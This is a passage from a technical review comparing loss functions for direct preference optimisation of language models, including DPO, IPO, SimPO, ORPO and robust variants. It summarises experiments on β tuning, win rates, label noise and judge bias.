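Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they changed only the shape of the loss. They used the Reddit summarisation data and all six losses in their family: logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage. To have a known standard of quality, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, relabelled all the pairs with it, and later used it as the judge. The policies were much smaller (the paper gives 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another).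 They trained policies over a wide range of β, each for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates, and measured each policy's win rate against a strong fixed opponent every 2,000 steps.

For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The peaks occurred at similar win rates and KL divergences. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

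The best β did depend on the loss, at around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly around 10 for the others. The behaviour of the losses near a margin of 0 explains only part of this. Based on that behaviour alone, the exponential loss should restrain the policy as strongly as the squared loss, yet its best β was closer to that of the logistic loss. The difference presumably comes from larger margins, where minimizing the squared loss reduces the margin but minimizing the exponential loss keeps increasing it.

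Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and used the language model PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their peaks were again similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, no loss clearly beat the others. The experiments used small models on a single task, so the result might not extend to general-purpose chatbots.

### Eight methods with a similar tuning budget

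*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025; expanded for ICML 2026) is a newer comparison that covers larger models and more varied prompts. In it, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared eight published methods. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

One experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged 500 summaries. Another used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 208,000 conversations and then trained on 61,135 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. This model was then tested on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests in which a language model judges the responses.

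| Method | Loss depends only on the score difference? | Adjusts for length? | Reddit win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Best β for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | 91.2% | 19.0% | 0.003 |
| IPO | Yes | No | 91.4% | 19.1% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Yes | Yes | 91.6% | 21.5% | 1 |
| ORPO | Yes | Yes | 90.2% | 20.9% | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | No | No | 92.6% | 17.3% | 0.003 |
| NCA | No | No | 91.8% | 15.1% | 0.0003 |
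| Cal-DPO | No | No | 91.4% | 15.2% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | No | Yes | 87.2% | 13.5% | 0.1 |

Before preference training, the models scored 35.6% on the Reddit task and 2.6% on Arena-Hard, so every method helped a great deal. The Arena-Hard figures have a margin of error of nearly two percentage points.

Most of these methods differ from DPO in several ways, but IPO uses the same implicit rewards and differs only in the shape of its loss. DPO and IPO get almost identical results on both tasks. This is good evidence that replacing the logistic loss with a squared one doesn't matter much, even though IPO was designed to fix a flaw in DPO.

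In this study, ORPO and ASFT both used the log-odds of a response as its score, adjusted for length, and neither used a reference policy. ORPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two scores, while ASFT applies it to each score separately. ORPO won 20.9% of the time on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.5% for ASFT, a much larger gap than the one between DPO and IPO.

Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. If both scores fall by 2, ORPO's loss stays at 0.13, but ASFT's drops from 1.36 to 0.63. The network can therefore lower ASFT's loss by shifting all of a prompt's scores together, without improving their order. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such shifts use up capacity the network could have used for harder pairs. They expect this to matter most on tasks of moderate difficulty, because the network has capacity to spare on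 an easy task and does badly on a very hard one with either kind of loss.

On Arena-Hard, every method that used only score differences beat every method that didn't, both with the larger Llama model and with Mistral 7B. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a split this extreme would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time for any one model. Results were mixed with the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers also trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and losses based on score differences did as well as the others or better.

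This gives some support to Bradley–Terry's assumption that only score differences matter. It doesn't support the logistic curve or show that a single score can represent human preferences.

### Why the curve matters so little

The best values of β suggest an explanation. For DPO with β = 0.003 to predict a preference of 80%, the preferred response must gain 462 in log-probability relative to the rejected one. For IPO with β = 0.001, the target is a gain of 500 on every pair. These targets are similar, and probably far beyond what the policy reaches in one pass through the data.

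Suppose training has produced a gain of 100 on some pair. DPO's margin is then 0.3, and the slope of its loss is still 85% of its starting value. IPO's margin is 0.1, and its slope is 80% of its starting value. Both methods have stayed throughout the run on a nearly straight part of their loss curves, where they do almost the same thing. Azar and colleagues' warning about the exact minimum of DPO's loss therefore has little bearing on a run that stops this early. The shape of the loss could matter more with a larger β, a higher learning rate or many passes through the same pairs.

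In this range, β mainly sets how soon the push weakens, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the policy moves. Tang and colleagues likewise found that, for a given β, stopping training at the right step could produce a chosen KL divergence and win rate.

### What else changes along with the loss

Researchers who propose a new loss usually change other parts of the method too. For example, the hinge loss in Tang and colleagues' experiments is often called SLiC, but the original SLiC, as Liu and colleagues write it out, has no reference policy and adds a supervised loss. A benchmark win for such a method is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of the loss's shape.

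The value of β has the largest measured effect. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 percentage points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with the larger Llama model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. Comparing methods at the same β can therefore produce almost any ranking. For a pair with one label, DPO behaves near the start of training like IPO with a quarter of DPO's β. In the four experiments where Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on summaries or chat, DPO's best β was between 3 and 10 times IPO's.

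The best learning rate also differs between models. For DPO and IPO, it was the highest rate tested with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the lowest tested with Mistral 7B. Both rates are at the edge of the tested range, so better ones may lie outside it. Tuning wasn't perfectly equal, because SimPO was tested at only one learning rate with the larger Llama model. SimPO still had the highest Arena-Hard score there, so more tuning could only have increased its lead.

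The effect of length correction, which divides a response's log-probability by its length, is harder to isolate. The three methods that use it, SimPO, ORPO and ASFT, also have no reference policy, while the other five have one. SimPO and ORPO had the two highest Arena-Hard scores, but ASFT had the lowest. SimPO's lead over DPO could come from the length correction, the lack of a reference policy, its offset, or partly from chance, since the margins of error overlap.

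The training schedule matters too. In its original form, ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. In a separate test on the larger Llama model, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in that form and 24.1% when supervised fine-tuning came first. DPO scored 23.4% after the same fine-tuning, so most of ORPO's apparent disadvantage came from its training schedule. Fine-tuning on 5–10% of the conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the full result.

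### Bradley–Terry against a plain classifier

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with their classifier, which ignores how responses were paired, in more than 12,000 runs. The runs trained reward models rather than policies, so the results apply to the first stage of RLHF and only indirectly to DPO.

Three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and their fine-tuned versions generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model served as the annotator. Sun and colleagues trained three reward models: a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier using the same kind of network, and a classifier using decision trees. Each of the three then selected the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the annotator model scored the selected response.

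The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry and held up better as more labels disagreed with the annotator's true ranking. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The study's error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. With noise held fixed, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotator satisfied Bradley–Terry's assumptions, so this result is not evidence that they are false. The annotator's reward difference was multiplied by a constant that set the noise level, and the sigmoid of that product gave the probability of a correct label, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data.

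Picking the best of 500 responses also depends only on the order of the rewards, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers would work in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the differences between rewards matters too.

The choice of pairs mattered at least as much as the choice of model. In one test, Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selected responses. Pairing the best response with the worst worked much better. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar to one another. A reward model can learn from such comparisons, but DPO can't use them directly, because the partition functions of two different prompts don't cancel.

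### Losses that aren't convex

Zhou and colleagues' theorems allow non-convex losses but don't show that they train better models. In the comparisons above, the non-convex Savage loss performed about as well as the five convex losses in Tang and colleagues' experiments. APO-Zero is also non-convex because it applies a sigmoid to each implicit reward separately. It had the highest win rate on Reddit summaries and the best Arena-Hard score among the methods that don't rely on score differences. A non-convex loss can evidently work, at least when training starts from a good reference policy.

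Lu and colleagues (2024) searched for new losses automatically. A language model wrote a loss function as code, the researchers trained a policy with it, and the language model saw the benchmark score before writing the next one. The loss they named DiscoPOP blends the logistic and exponential losses:

loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + w × e^(−Δ), where w = σ(Δ/0.05)

and Δ is the margin. It is almost purely logistic for pairs in the wrong order and almost purely exponential for pairs in the right order. At a margin of 0 the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so the blend has to climb from one to the other. It equals 0.79 at a margin of −0.12, 0.85 at 0 and 0.88 at 0.07, and only then starts to fall.

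Training starts at a margin of 0, so DiscoPOP initially pushes every pair in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues nevertheless reported good results, including on tasks they hadn't used in the search. The bump is narrow, since at β = 0.05 a margin of −0.12 is a change of only 2.4 in relative log-probability, which is small for a whole response. Updates from other pairs presumably carry many pairs past it. DiscoPOP falls outside even Zhou and colleagues' broad class, which requires the loss to fall whenever the margin grows. It was also selected from many candidates, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a loss is.

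### The capped exponential loss

Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of their own, using an exponential loss with a cap, a:

loss = e^(−Δ) if Δ is at least log(2/a)

loss = a − (a²/4) × e^Δ otherwise

The two pieces meet with the same height and slope, and the loss never exceeds a. The plain exponential loss is very steep for pairs in the wrong order, with a slope of 20 at a margin of −3, compared with 0.95 for the logistic loss. If such a pair is mislabeled, training with the exponential loss will distort the policy to fit the mistake. The capped loss limits this effect because its slope is never steeper than a/2 and shrinks towards 0 for pairs that are further in the wrong order.

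The same feature causes trouble when judges disagree. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer the first response. If its margin Δ is larger than log(a/2), the expected loss is

(1 − p) × a + e^(−Δ) × (p − (1 − p) × a²/4)

When the odds p/(1 − p) are greater than a²/4, the last bracket is positive, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The minority's votes have lost too much influence to stop the margin from rising. If the odds are lower, the best margin is finite and the same as for the plain exponential loss. The slopes below are all absolute values at a margin of −3.

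| Loss | Slope | No finite best margin for preferences above | Win rate against the plain exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 3 | 0.11 | 69% | 53.0% |
| Cap of 6 | 0.45 | 90% | 54.5% |
| Cap of 10 | 1.24 | 96% | 44.6% |
| Plain exponential | 20.1 | Only unanimous preferences | – |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.95 | Only unanimous preferences | Not tested |

A low cap therefore protects more against wrong labels but treats more preferences as if they were unanimous. An 80% preference has no finite best margin with a cap of 3, but has a best margin of 0.69 with a cap of 6.

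Zhou and colleagues got these win rates by training the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for 200 steps of eight pairs each. That is 1,600 pairs, or less than 3% of UltraFeedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2, and each win rate is an average over two runs. The researchers describe this as a toy experiment that can't support firm conclusions.

They are right to be cautious. If the two runs behind an average differed by just one percentage point, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend 6.4 points in each direction, which is more than any of the observed differences from 50%. The order of the results also suggests that much of the variation is noise. A higher cap brings the loss closer to the plain exponential, so a cap of 10 should have the smallest effect, but it had the largest, and in the wrong direction.

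The comparison also leaves out DPO's logistic loss, which has much less need for a cap because its slope never exceeds 1. Training also used gradient clipping, which limits the total size of each update and so already restrains the exponential loss when its gradient is large. The experiment shows that a model can train with this non-convex loss for a short time without obvious harm, but it gives no reason to prefer this loss to DPO's.

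### When labels are flipped

Robustness to wrong labels is the most plausible practical reason to change the shape of the loss. The simplest kind of noise flips each label with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, DPO learns a preference of 74% where the true figure is 80%.

Label smoothing makes this worse. With ε = 0.1 it lowers the prediction again, from 74% to 69%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed a loss that undoes the flips, known as robust DPO:

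loss = −log σ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing is equivalent to adding εΔ to DPO's loss, so it adjusts the loss in the opposite direction from robust DPO. In the example, robust DPO subtracts Δ/8, which returns the best prediction to 80%. The researchers reported that robust DPO withstood flipped labels better than DPO and label smoothing did, on both film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data.

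Robust DPO has two drawbacks when each pair has only one label. Its extra term lowers the loss at a constant rate as the margin grows, whereas the gradient of the ordinary DPO loss shrinks toward zero. The correction also requires an estimate of ε, and with one label per pair it is hard to tell flipped labels from genuine disagreement.

*Square χPO*, by a different group (Zhou and colleagues), corrects the labels instead. It writes them as 1 and −1, so an 80% preference has an average label of 0.6. Flipping 10% of labels shrinks this to 0.48, and multiplying every label by 1.25 restores it. The flips may be deliberate, since randomly changing some answers protects annotators' privacy, and in that case the developer knows ε exactly.

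*Square χPO* also considers a harsher kind of noise, in which an adversary can choose a fraction of the labels. No rescaling can correct for this, so the proof relies on the bounded squared loss, which is the same as the Savage loss. The method also changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Its guarantees are theoretical, and Tang and colleagues' tests of the Savage curve didn't include deliberately flipped labels.

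Random flips may do less damage than these corrections imply. For mild preferences, flipping a fraction ε of labels multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels flipped, mild preferences look about 20% weaker, which has the same effect as raising β by about 25%. A developer who tunes β on a reliable benchmark will cancel much of this effect without knowing that any labels were wrong. Flips still make each label less informative, so the developer needs more labels.

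Systematic errors are a harder problem. If an AI judge consistently prefers longer answers, no choice of loss curve can reveal the bias, because the comparisons would look the same if the preference for length were real. The developer has to find the bias another way, such as by checking a sample of the labels by hand.
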